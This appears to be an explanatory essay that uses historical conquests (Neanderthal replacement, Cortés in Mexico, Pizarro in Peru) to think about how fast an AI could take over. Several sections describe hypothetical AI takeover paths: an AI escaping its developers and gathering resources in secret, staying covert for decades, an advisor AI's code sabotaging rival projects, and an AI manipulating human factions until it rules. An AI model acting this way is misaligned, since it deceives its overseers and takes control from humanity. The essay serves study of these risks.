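# How quickly groups with superior knowledge, technology or organisation have gained decisive control, and what this implies for AI takeover

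## What decisive control means and how its speed is measured

Groups with better weapons, more knowledge or better organisation than their neighbours have sometimes taken control of populations far larger than themselves. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently used these episodes as evidence about whether an AI far more capable than people could take control of the world, and how long it would need. Some expect it would take hours or days, others months or years.

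History offers no single answer to how quickly such groups gain control, partly because the answer depends on what counts as control. On 16 November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 Spanish soldiers captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in an afternoon. Spain took about forty more years to end Inca resistance, capturing the last Inca ruler, Tupac Amaru, in 1572. The conquest can therefore be cited as a fast precedent or a slow one. Comparing such cases with each other, or with a forecast about AI, requires an agreed definition of control and agreed rules for when to start and stop timing.

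### Decisive strategic advantage

The debate's central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination", as quoted in Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). The holder of such an advantage could use it to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, but might not. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, explains a singleton as a single decision-making agency for the whole world, strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely than a human group to form one. One of Grace's readers suggested that this could be because an AI might not share human aversion to risk. At even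 odds of world supremacy or destruction, the reader argued, the United States of the 1940s would probably have declined the gamble, while such an AI might accept it.

Decisive control requires a large advantage, and how large depends on the period. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder may have to be safe from every present and future attack. Sotala defines a lesser "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten human society with a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. Whoever commands the arsenal of a large nuclear power already has this lesser advantage, but it does not let them rule the world.

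*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines such an advantage as the ability, and the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. Pimpale uses this narrower definition because "world domination" is hard to check against a real case. Since the definition includes will, the same weapon can be decisive for one actor and useless to another. A disease that kills 99% of humanity might suit a terrorist group, but no democracy would release it. The advantage also doesn't have to involve a war. Pimpale's example is an enforceable treaty that pools AI research in one international project and punishes states that defect. Including will helps predict what an actor would do, but when measuring how quickly an actor gained the advantage, it helps to treat will and ability separately, because a government that already has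 the weapons can change its mind overnight about using them.

Whether anyone could gain such an advantage depends on how far ahead the leader is and for how long. In Grace's summary of Bostrom, the leaders of past technology projects were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next contender. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. It quotes several adherents, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who finds it plausible that a lead of only months would be enough if AI improved explosively in that time.

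Grace's summary includes a dissent by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or alliance in wartime, and that large groups then overtake the small group that started ahead. He said a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One reader objected that the team would only have to outmatch a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, rather than outproduce all of it. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that the key question was whether a rapid and unexpected jump in capability was possible.

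### Takeoff, takeover and arrival date

Bostrom's word for that jump is takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's instalment on the preceding chapter, gives the three speeds Bostrom distinguishes. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (A takeoff of several weeks falls between the categories.) Behind them stands a simple relation:

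rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. Bostrom expects effort to rise once machines reach human level, because their new abilities will attract money and attention. He expects it to rise again after crossover, his term for the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself. If effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Growth is faster if recalcitrance falls, and slows down if recalcitrance rises steeply enough. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, but does not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* replies that the argument relies on unstated assumptions, including that crossover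 is close to human level or that growth is already explosive before crossover.

Even takeoff has no agreed start and finish. Bostrom's takeoff starts at human-level intelligence and passes through several higher levels, including one at which a single system matches the whole of civilisation. A forecaster who stops at an earlier level will report a shorter takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that starts when AI slightly speeds up research and ends when AI can fully replace human researchers, which is about where Bostrom's takeoff starts. Two forecasts of a three-year takeoff could therefore cover almost entirely different periods.

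Takeover, as distinct from takeoff, means gaining control against the will of those who held it, and it can be quicker or slower than takeoff. An AI might become superintelligent within days and then do nothing visible for a generation. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a system that does not age has good reason to be patient and covert. Sotala describes a reason to act sooner. If two AI systems could each win after long enough preparation, each runs a growing risk that the other moves first, so each does best to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. The argument for patience therefore looks weaker in a world with several advanced systems of similar strength, which Pimpale expects if today's methods keep producing gains over months and years.

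An arrival date is a point on the calendar rather than a length of time. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the dates when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In one survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Similarly, a forecast of an AI takeover "within a year" gives a date but leaves open whether the takeover would last an afternoon or the whole year.

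Pimpale proposes another measure, breakout time, which is how long an actor would need to control a superintelligent AI to gain a decisive advantage from it. A rogue employee might control the AI for a few hours, and the officers behind a military coup for a few days. Breakout time can be much shorter than the takeover that follows, provided the AI produces something in that time, such as a weapon or a plan, that the actor can keep using after losing access.

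### Four kinds of edge

An edge is any advantage one group holds over another, and four kinds come up repeatedly. Individual intelligence is how well a single mind solves new problems. Accumulated knowledge is what a group has learned and passed on. Technology is the equipment the group can make or buy. Organisation is its ability to get many people or machines to act together.

The differences matter for speed because the four grow at different rates. In Bostrom's analysis, as *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, organisations are hard to improve: people everywhere spend enormous effort on it, and the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. An AI might gain knowledge very quickly, because people have already written it down and a machine can read the whole internet. A commenter on the summary asked why a machine able to read that fast would not have done so long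 before it reached human level. Events have supported this objection, since developers train today's language models on much of the public internet from the outset, which leaves less room for a sudden gain in knowledge later.

Most historical conquests rested on the last three kinds. A child born in Spain in 1500 and brought up in Cusco would have grown up with an Inca's skills and no special power over other Incas. Pizarro's men had steel, horses and guns, and they knew how Hernán Cortés had seized a ruler in Mexico a decade earlier. Modern humans and Neanderthals are the main case in which individual intelligence may have differed, but researchers dispute whether it did.

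History is therefore only an analogy for AI, and it could lead us to overestimate or underestimate how quickly an AI would gain control. A group with much greater individual intelligence might build up the other three edges far faster than any human society has. But *Superintelligence 6* reports the technology writer Kevin Kelly's view that faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. Spain's conquerors also had their own hands, horses and ships, while an AI that still depends on people to run its power stations and repair its hardware would start without an equivalent.

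Organisation is easy to overlook in the case of AI. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program could together be more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different owners control them and they do not act as one. One of Grace's readers offered Mexico and Peru as examples of a decisive advantage, since a few hundred Spaniards had twice defeated millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had taken rulers hostage, brought diseases to which their opponents had no immunity, and gained many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, answered that an AI would find human allies too and that the comparison still holds. He seems right about alliances, since recruiting allies takes organisation. But the Spaniards did not plan the epidemics, which were not an edge in any of the four senses, so an estimate of how fast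 skill alone can conquer should leave out their effect.

### Preparation, seizure and consolidation

Every case divides into three phases. In preparation, the group builds the means to take control. In seizure, it defeats or captures the centre of power, and in consolidation, it makes its control last. The measured speed depends heavily on which phase is timed, as the Peruvian dates show.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time elapsed |
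|---|---|---|
| Spanish crown grants Pizarro the right of conquest, July 1529 | Capture of Atahualpa, November 1532 | 3 years 4 months |
| Ambush of Atahualpa's party, 16 November 1532 | Capture of Atahualpa, the same day | Hours at most |
| Capture of Atahualpa | Spaniards take the capital, Cusco, November 1533 | 1 year |
| Capture of Atahualpa | Capture of Tupac Amaru, 1572 | About 40 years |
| Crown grant | Capture of Tupac Amaru | About 43 years |

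Preparation should be counted from when a group begins assembling the means for a particular takeover. Otherwise it could stretch back without limit, since Pizarro's guns depended on centuries of European metalworking. Seizure begins with the first open move against the centre of power and ends when the old rulers can no longer direct a defence from it. The length of the seizure in Peru is still open to argument, because it took an afternoon if the centre of power was the emperor and a year if it was the capital and the army defending it.

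Consolidation ends when no remaining organised rival could reverse the result. The fall of Cusco is too early an end date for the Spanish conquest of the Incas, because an Inca army besieged the Spaniards there for ten months from May 1536. For some purposes 1572 may be too late, because by then the surviving Inca state held one mountainous region and had little prospect of recovering the rest.

The same choices affect AI scenarios. In what Sotala calls the classic takeover, an AI escapes from its developers, gathers influence and resources in secret, and then strikes. If the secret phase lasts three years and the strike lasts a day, it is accurate to say the takeover took either one day or three years. Only the strike should be compared with the afternoon in 1532. Sotala's gradual takeover is harder to time. Companies, governments and individuals hand over functions to AI systems because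 it benefits them, until they depend on those systems, and no single day counts as the seizure. No single step overrides anyone's will, so the process becomes a takeover in the strict sense only if people later try to take back control and fail.

### Control of a state, a region, a market or the world

How long a takeover takes also depends on how much there is to control. In a coup, the plotters take over a state whose army, tax offices and courts already exist and mostly keep working under new orders. Conquerors of a region usually have to defeat several powers and then build an administration, often while relying on a long supply line.

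A company that controls a market has a weaker kind of power. It can set prices and shut out competitors, but it is still subject to a state that could break it up. In the discussion of Grace's summary, Christiano argued that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to lose its assets to force than to start taking the world's resources without serious consequences. Sotala sketches a scenario in which Google goes from controlling a market to being the dominant world power without a coup or conquest. It follows the advice of a strategic advisor AI and grows too powerful for society to stop, while the AI's code quietly sabotages rival projects.

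Bostrom's term applies to control of the whole world, which no group has ever achieved, so this is the one level with no precedent to time. It also has the most separate centres of power. Plotters may need to capture only the capital to control a country, but a group that took over one of the nine states with nuclear weapons would still face the other eight. Pimpale concludes that a decisive advantage has to defeat retaliation, either by removing an opponent's ability or will to strike back or by making the attacker able to withstand retaliation or indifferent to it.

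## Modern humans and Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans, *Homo sapiens*, spread there from Africa and eventually became the only humans in the region. This is the main case in which the two groups may have differed in individual intelligence, and the replacement was very slow. Nobody planned it, and neither population had a capital or a ruler to capture, so the only interval to measure is the time both lived in Europe before the Neanderthals disappeared.

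### How long the overlap lasted

The best-known estimate comes from *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (Higham et al., 2014), which dated 40 sites from Russia to Spain. It dated the end of the Neanderthals by the last Mousterian tools, a stone industry that archaeologists attribute to them, and the arrival of modern humans by the earliest sites of another industry, the Uluzzian. It estimated that the Mousterian ended between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago, after an overlap of 2,600 to 5,400 years, both at 95.4% probability. At 28 years per generation, the overlap lasted roughly 90 to 190 generations.

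Radiocarbon dating is difficult at this age because less than half a per cent of a bone's original radiocarbon remains after 45,000 years. If just 1% of the carbon in a sample that old is modern, the bone will appear about 10,000 years too young. Higham's team therefore purified the collagen in the bones before dating it (University of Oxford, *Neanderthals and modern humans ‘overlapped’ in Europe for up to 5,400 years*, 2014). They could not confirm earlier claims that Neanderthals had survived longest in southern Iberia. Purification does not show which species made the stone tools on which many of the dates rely, and the archaeologist Wil Roebroeks cautioned in the Associated Press's *Neanderthals and humans had 'ample time' to mix* (2014) that nobody had conclusively linked those tools to either one.

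Archaeologists are also unlikely ever to find the first or last trace of a population. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens and Neanderthals* (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022) uses the spacing of known finds to estimate how far the true limits lie beyond them. From 66 radiocarbon dates, it calculates an overlap of 1,400 to 2,900 years in France and northern Spain. The lower figures take Neanderthal bones as the end point, while the higher ones take the Châtelperronian, a tool industry that most archaeologists attribute to Neanderthals. It also uses a newer calibration curve, which corrects for a period between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago when the radiocarbon clock ran almost twice as fast as it should. Higham's estimate predates that correction, which may shorten the whole transition.

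Other finds point to a longer overlap. Modern humans had reached Bulgaria and the Czech Republic by 47,000 to 45,000 years ago, and a child's tooth from Grotte Mandrin may show that they were in south-eastern France about 54,000 years ago. Counting from that tooth, the overlap lasted about 14,000 years, or 500 generations. But these early groups seem to have left no descendants in present-day Europe, and Djakovic and colleagues describe them as small, unsuccessful migrations. Any advantage the first modern humans in Europe had was not enough to displace the Neanderthals.

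The overlap also varied by region. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) estimates it at 3,300 years or more in the upper Danube basin and almost zero in northern Europe. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) cites two genetic estimates for the main period of interbreeding, 50,500 to 43,500 and 49,000 to 45,000 years ago. Both periods ended more than two thousand years before the Mousterian did, although the interbreeding may have happened outside Europe.

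### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Of the possible explanations, a difference in intelligence matters most for the comparison with AI but has the least direct evidence. Neanderthal brains were about as large as those of modern humans, though differently shaped. Geneticists have found a few modern human gene variants that Neanderthals lacked and that alter the growth of brain tissue in the laboratory, but nobody knows how these affected thought. The archaeology is ambiguous too. Some Châtelperronian sites contain blades, bone tools and personal ornaments, but either Neanderthals or modern humans could have made them. If Neanderthals did, they could invent or learn much of what the newcomers knew.

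Many researchers instead emphasise population size and the connections between groups. Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, mapped the habitat that would have suited each population and the links between the best regions. They found that Neanderthal regions were less well connected than those of modern humans. Ariane Burke told ScienceAlert that such networks work as a "safety net", because neighbouring groups can share news of animal migrations or let each other onto their land in a crisis.

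*Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal* (Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much food Europe offered as the climate changed, then simulated how bands of both species grew, shrank and moved. The arrival of modern humans made Neanderthal extinction more likely even when modern humans had no selective advantage. Superior minds were therefore unnecessary in the model, but this does not show that the two populations were equally able. If modern humans lived more densely on the same land, the reason could have been better tools, wider cooperation or greater intelligence.

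*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence against the idea that Neanderthals died out because they were isolated. It reports DNA recovered from 27 individuals at ten sites in Belgium and France. The best-preserved genome, from someone who lived about 45,000 years ago, lacks the long identical stretches that result when close relatives have children. Harmful mutations had not built up over time either. These Neanderthals still died out, although they lived in larger or better-connected groups than those in Siberia's Altai mountains.

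The Neanderthal population collapse may have come too late to show in their genes. Popular Archaeology's *Population dynamics of late Neanderthals* describes evidence from mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother, that Neanderthal numbers fell sharply from about 45,000 years ago and reached their lowest point about 3,000 years later.

Climate change alone now seems a poor explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. They had already survived several ice ages, and Burke and colleagues found that good habitat persisted as the climate changed. *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales* (Rueda, 2026) reports that in simulations by Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues, Neanderthals died out only 2% of the time when the modern human population stayed low. A worsening climate could still have made Neanderthals easier to displace by shrinking and scattering their population.

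Modern humans and Neanderthals certainly interbred, since most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) explores whether repeated small immigrations could have absorbed the Neanderthals into the newcomers' population. If that happened throughout Europe, some late Neanderthals should have had recent modern human ancestors. Geneticists now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report that none had such ancestry. By contrast, all 13 modern human genomes from Eurasia older than 40,000 years contain Neanderthal DNA. Absorption remains possible, because the children of mixed couples may have grown up mainly in modern human groups, but steady dilution of Neanderthal communities would not produce this pattern.

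Chance matters because small populations can die out through bad luck, such as a few hard winters or a generation with too few girls. It can explain why Neanderthals disappeared from one valley before another. But if chance were the complete explanation, it would be a coincidence that Neanderthals had lasted about 400,000 years and then died out soon after modern humans arrived.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

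| Explanation | Finding that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive difference | Neanderthals lost ground even where they matched the newcomers in numbers, connections and techniques |
| Numbers and connections | Isolated groups vanished first and well-connected ones lasted longest |
| Climate | Neanderthals declined during cold phases in regions modern humans had not reached |
| Interbreeding | Late Neanderthals had recent modern human ancestors |
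| Chance | Disappearances followed no pattern of climate, contact or isolation |

Apart from the ancestry test, most of these comparisons need more precise dates than archaeologists have. The population decline that began about 45,000 years ago came after the first modern humans had reached Europe and while the food supply was shrinking, so it is consistent with both competition and climate as causes.

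### Knowledge built up over generations

A group can have better techniques without having better brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that human power rests mainly on cumulative culture, the knowledge that people inherit, improve a little and pass on. No individual could work out most of this knowledge alone. As evidence, Henrich cites cases in which capable, well-equipped Europeans starved in places where local people had raised families for centuries.

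In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people who lived there gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo, but not the full method of preparing it. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the traditional preparation reduces its effect. Burke and Wills weakened and died while eating large amounts of nardoo. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a rescue party came.

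John Franklin's Arctic expedition ended worse. Its two ships, carrying 129 men, became trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846, and every man died. Inuit lived in the same region by hunting seals through the ice, sewing fur clothing and building snow houses. The comparison is imperfect because Inuit hunted in small groups, and the island might not have fed a hundred extra men whatever they knew. Still, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903 with a crew of six and came through safely. In those two years he learned what he needed about dress and travel from the Netsilik Inuit, who had developed their methods over many generations.

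Europeans took control of Australia and the Arctic despite both disasters. People needed local knowledge to live in a place, but who ruled it depended more on ships, guns and numbers of people. As Henrich argues, those were also products of accumulated culture.

By the same reasoning, modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without being cleverer. A larger population has more people to make discoveries and more teachers to keep skills from dying out, and better skills allow it to feed more people. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (2026) describes how this feedback can lead to two stable states, a small population with little culture and a large one with much more. Two equally intelligent populations could settle into different states, but a slight difference in intelligence could also be enough to move one of them into the larger state. The size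 of the eventual gap in power is therefore a bad guide to any difference in individual intelligence.

### The analogy with other animals

People who expect a more intelligent AI to take control often point to other animals. Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, although gorillas are much stronger. Proponents attribute this to humans' greater intelligence and conclude that an AI that surpassed humans by a similar margin would control humanity's fate.

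This argument has some force as a claim about the eventual outcome. Physical strength did not protect gorillas, and humans did not need to hate them to destroy their forests. A large enough advantage in learning, planning and cooperation can leave another species with no way to regain control. Intelligence still matters alongside cumulative culture, since a gorilla raised in a human family can't learn to build a rifle. But the example doesn't show how large a lead an AI would need over people who already have science, states and armies, because gorillas had nothing comparable.

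The analogy is much weaker on speed. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, with brains of about today's size for nearly all of that time. Yet humans were one large mammal among many for most of that period. They would have become dominant near its start if individual intelligence had set the pace. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and humans gained the power to decide the fate of almost every other large species even more recently. Human brains changed little over those 12,000 years, while knowledge and population grew enormously.

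Both grew slowly for biological reasons. Even at 3% a year, which is very fast for humans, a population takes about 230 years to grow from a thousand people to a million. Each new person then spends many years learning what the previous generation knew. Better ideas could spread only as fast as people could travel and teach.

One reply is that an AI would escape these limits, because software can be copied in minutes and each copy has everything the original has learned. It also would not have to rediscover farming or physics, which its training data already cover. The two winters Amundsen spent learning Inuit methods would then be a better comparison than the centuries it took to develop them, and even two winters may be far longer than an AI would need.

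This reply shows that an AI takeover need not be slow just because human dominance was, but it doesn't show that a takeover would be fast. An AI that learned from human records would at first have only knowledge that its opponents also have. To get ahead, it would have to make discoveries, which slow experiments could delay, or use the existing knowledge better than they do. Some useful knowledge is also missing from the records. The explorers at Cooper Creek could watch people eat nardoo every day and still not learn the step that made it safe.

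## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

Spain's conquests in Mexico and Peru took years rather than millennia. In *Si Sheppard*, an interview with the military historian Si Sheppard, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) calls them perhaps the most shocking events in human history. He thinks an AI takeover would have precedents, because outsiders with obscure aims have already used better technology and shrewd diplomacy to take over a far larger society.

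### Mexico

Spanish expeditions sailed from Cuba to the Mexican coast in 1517 and 1518 (Hassig 2016, *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*). In October 1518 the governor of Cuba chose Hernán Cortés to lead a third, then tried to stop him. Cortés sailed anyway and landed near Veracruz on 22 April 1519 (Discover Magazine, *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*) with about 500 men, some 15 horses and a few cannon. His target was the Aztec empire, a network of city-states that paid tribute to Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people where Mexico City now stands.

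Cortés's most important ally was Tlaxcala, an independent state that had held off the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans and their Otomi neighbours fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before joining them (David Carballo, *Native conquistadors*, Oxford University Press, 2021). Tlaxcalan warriors accompanied Cortés into Tenochtitlan on 8 November.

The Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into his capital. In *Burying the White Gods*, Townsend (2003) argues that he knew by then that they won battles on open ground, and that he could not risk heavy losses in a fight outside the city because his subject towns would have rebelled. She rejects the familiar story that he took the Spaniards for gods.

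Cortés told the Spanish king that he had seized Moctezuma a week after entering Tenochtitlan and ruled through him for more than five months. Townsend, drawing on work by the historian Francis Brooks, thinks the arrest probably happened in April 1520. Cortés sent nobody news of his triumph during those months, although he had men who could build a ship. His account also describes Moctezuma as a captive in some places and as plainly in charge in others. The friar Diego Durán later recorded eighty days of confinement, which fits an arrest in spring. Cortés had a legal reason to claim an earlier date. His king could annex only territory that submitted willingly or lost a just war, and if Moctezuma had already submitted, the uprising that followed would count as treason.

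By Townsend's dating, Cortés spent his first five months in Tenochtitlan as a guest, then had less than three months of doubtful control while holding Moctezuma hostage. In the spring of 1520 a second Spanish force, about twice the size of his own, landed with orders to arrest him. Cortés hurried to the coast, defeated its commander, Pánfilo de Narváez, and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile the men he had left behind massacred worshippers at a festival, and the city's people, the Mexica, rose against them. Moctezuma died during the fighting.

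On the night of 30 June the Spaniards tried to slip out along a causeway, using a portable bridge to cross the gaps. The Mexica captured the bridge and killed the men stranded behind it, according to the American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico*. Townsend estimates that 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans died.

The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. Smallpox swept through central Mexico that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. On 26 December Cortés marched back towards the lake with 10,000 Tlaxcalan warriors, according to John Walker in Warfare History Network. On 31 December he took the nearby city of Texcoco, which World History Encyclopedia describes as an invaluable base and source of supply. The siege of Tenochtitlan lasted from 26 May to 13 August 1521, when the city's last ruler, Cuauhtémoc, surrendered.

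At a parade in late April, Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and handgunners, about 700 other foot soldiers and 18 guns. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* puts his native allies at 80,000 and the defenders at 100,000 to 300,000. Other estimates of the allied force go as high as 200,000. The figures for native armies are rough, but by any of these estimates Spaniards made up about 1% or less of the attackers.

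According to Patel's introduction, opponents often outnumbered the Spaniards by 100 or even 1,000 to one, and native people made up 99% of the Spanish side. The ratio leaves out these native allies. If they are counted, the two sides at Tenochtitlan may have been about equal in number.

### Peru

*Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo's notes on William Prescott's nineteenth-century history of both conquests, records that Pizarro interviewed Cortés before his own conquest of Peru. The Incas did not know what had happened to the Aztecs, although Tenochtitlan had fallen eleven years before Pizarro met the Inca emperor.

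An epidemic, probably smallpox, reached Peru before the Spaniards did. In the late 1520s it killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and two of his other sons fought a civil war for the throne. One of them, Atahualpa, had just won when Pizarro's 168 men reached the town of Cajamarca in November 1532. He came to meet them with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. Pizarro's men ambushed them without help from local allies, so the Spaniards really were outnumbered many times over.

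Atahualpa's armies stayed back, apparently for fear of getting him killed. The Spaniards used him to issue orders and collect a huge ransom while they waited for more men. About 150 reinforcements arrived in April 1533. The Spaniards executed Atahualpa in July and marched on the capital, Cusco, with the support of Andeans who had opposed him. They entered it in November and installed another member of the royal family, Manco Inca, as a puppet ruler.

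Manco escaped, raised a revolt and besieged Cusco from May 1536. His army wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not take the city. As his followers drifted away, he retreated to Vilcabamba, in the mountains. The factions of Pizarro and his partner, Diego de Almagro, then went to war with each other, and Vilcabamba held out until 1572. The archaeologist Alan Covey treats Vilcabamba as a strategic centre of continued resistance rather than a court in exile, in one of the recent books reviewed in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024).

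Divided into phases, the two conquests look like this:

| Phase | Mexico | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | October 1518 to April 1520: 18 months | July 1529 to November 1532: 3 years 4 months |
| Seizure | April 1520 to August 1521: 16 months | November 1532 to November 1533: 1 year |
| Consolidation | August 1521 to about 1542: about 20 years | November 1533 to 1572: almost 39 years |

The seizure of power in Mexico is counted here from Moctezuma's arrest, using Townsend's date for it. If Cortés was truthful in placing the arrest in November 1519, the seizure took 21 months. The year 1542 was chosen because Spaniards and tens of thousands of native soldiers put down the Mixtón revolt in western Mexico then, but an earlier or later date would also be defensible.

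One reader of Kokotajlo's notes argued that the Spaniards had not conquered either empire by the 1530s, because most people there still lived under local rulers. Kokotajlo replied that by this standard Alexander never conquered Persia. He proposed asking instead when the invaded people lost their last realistic chance to drive the invaders out. In Peru that was probably early 1537, when Manco's siege failed, a little over four years after Cajamarca. That date seems the most useful for comparison with AI, because a society that can no longer reverse a takeover has lost control even if daily life has barely changed.

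### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2020) used the conquests to argue against the common assumption that an AI system could take over the world only if it became stronger than everyone else combined. He compared Cortés and Pizarro with Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers. He thought three such conquerors from one corner of Europe in under thirty years were too many to explain by luck or individual genius. All three began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, had to learn local politics as they went, and spent much of their time fighting or plotting against other Europeans.

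Kokotajlo accepted that technology mattered, but thought the Spanish lead was modest. He doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and expert training in its use, would have conquered Mexico. He suggested that they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Spaniards had gained from experience. Spain had already subdued the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, while the Aztecs and Incas were dealing with Europeans for the first time.

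A few months later, in a talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described how a small force grows. It persuades some people to obey it, wins a battle with their help, and uses the victory to attract others. It never has to defeat all its rivals at once, and some of them join it without a fight. In his essay, he imagined an AI doing something similar by advising one human faction. The faction would defeat its rivals, and by the end the AI would hold the real power, using the people who obeyed it to suppress the rest.

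This is a good reply to the assumption that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else. The thought experiment about the 500 warriors is less convincing because it removes the Spaniards' ships as well as their experience. Townsend considers those ships more important than any weapon or horse Cortés had with him, since they could keep bringing more of both.

### Disease and civil war

The main objection to the essay was that disease largely explained the conquests. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that Old World diseases had wrecked both empires, killing up to 90% or more of the population. He pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases and Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century. He suggested that if epidemics were decisive, the lesson for AI was about engineered pandemics rather than small advantages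 in skill.

Kokotajlo replied that no epidemic had helped Albuquerque, and that Africa was a poor test if malaria had kept Europeans out. He added that even if disease had removed nine-tenths of the Aztecs' strength, the lesson would still be that a small force can beat an opponent 1,000 times its size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine people in ten loses its ability to act together, so its strength falls by much more than nine-tenths.

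Their disagreement is therefore about whether the empires could still organise a defence. On the whole, they could. The Mexica replaced Cuitláhuac within months, and his successor held Tenochtitlan for eleven weeks against a huge army. Atahualpa commanded large forces fresh from victory. The 90% figure also covers roughly a century of repeated epidemics, and far fewer people had died by the time Tenochtitlan or Cusco fell.

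The order of events in Mexico supports Kokotajlo too. Tlaxcala joined Cortés a year before the smallpox outbreak and took him back in July 1520, when he was at his weakest and the epidemic had not yet struck. But the Spanish were routed in the only battle inside Tenochtitlan before smallpox. Cortés returned with many more allies, who might have been enough to take the city without the disease, but nobody can know.

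In response to the criticism, Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He withdrew it after reading three long histories. One reason, given in his notes on Prescott, was his estimate that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%, because Cortés had "ruled all Mexico for several months" before it arrived. If Townsend is right about Moctezuma's arrest, that period of rule hardly existed. Prescott, writing in the 1840s, followed the conquerors' own version of events.

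The caveat therefore seems fair for Mexico and Peru. An epidemic struck both empires, and Peru had just been through a civil war that left a defeated party looking for help, so neither case shows that a small force would have beaten a healthy and settled opponent. Kokotajlo's better argument is that disruption is common. Ordinary wars and succession disputes also produce factions that will side with an outsider, and it may not matter to the outsider what caused the division.

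### How large the Spanish edge was

Kokotajlo may have underestimated the technological gap. Steel, cavalry and close, disciplined infantry formations had long been used in Europe and Asia, but Native American armies had never faced them. Townsend describes a huge military divide. On open ground the Spaniards were nearly invincible, because their armour stopped most arrows and three horsemen could turn a desperate fight into a rout. When Cortés resumed the war after his expulsion, he fought for several weeks before losing a Spaniard.

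The Spaniards' edge depended heavily on terrain, however. It shrank on causeways and in narrow passes, where Townsend counts at least two ambushes that each killed more than forty Spaniards. Patel is right that the conquerors won many battles without losing a man, but they lost men in the battles that decided who held Tenochtitlan. The New World Encyclopedia estimates that between 450 and 860 Spaniards died in the siege.

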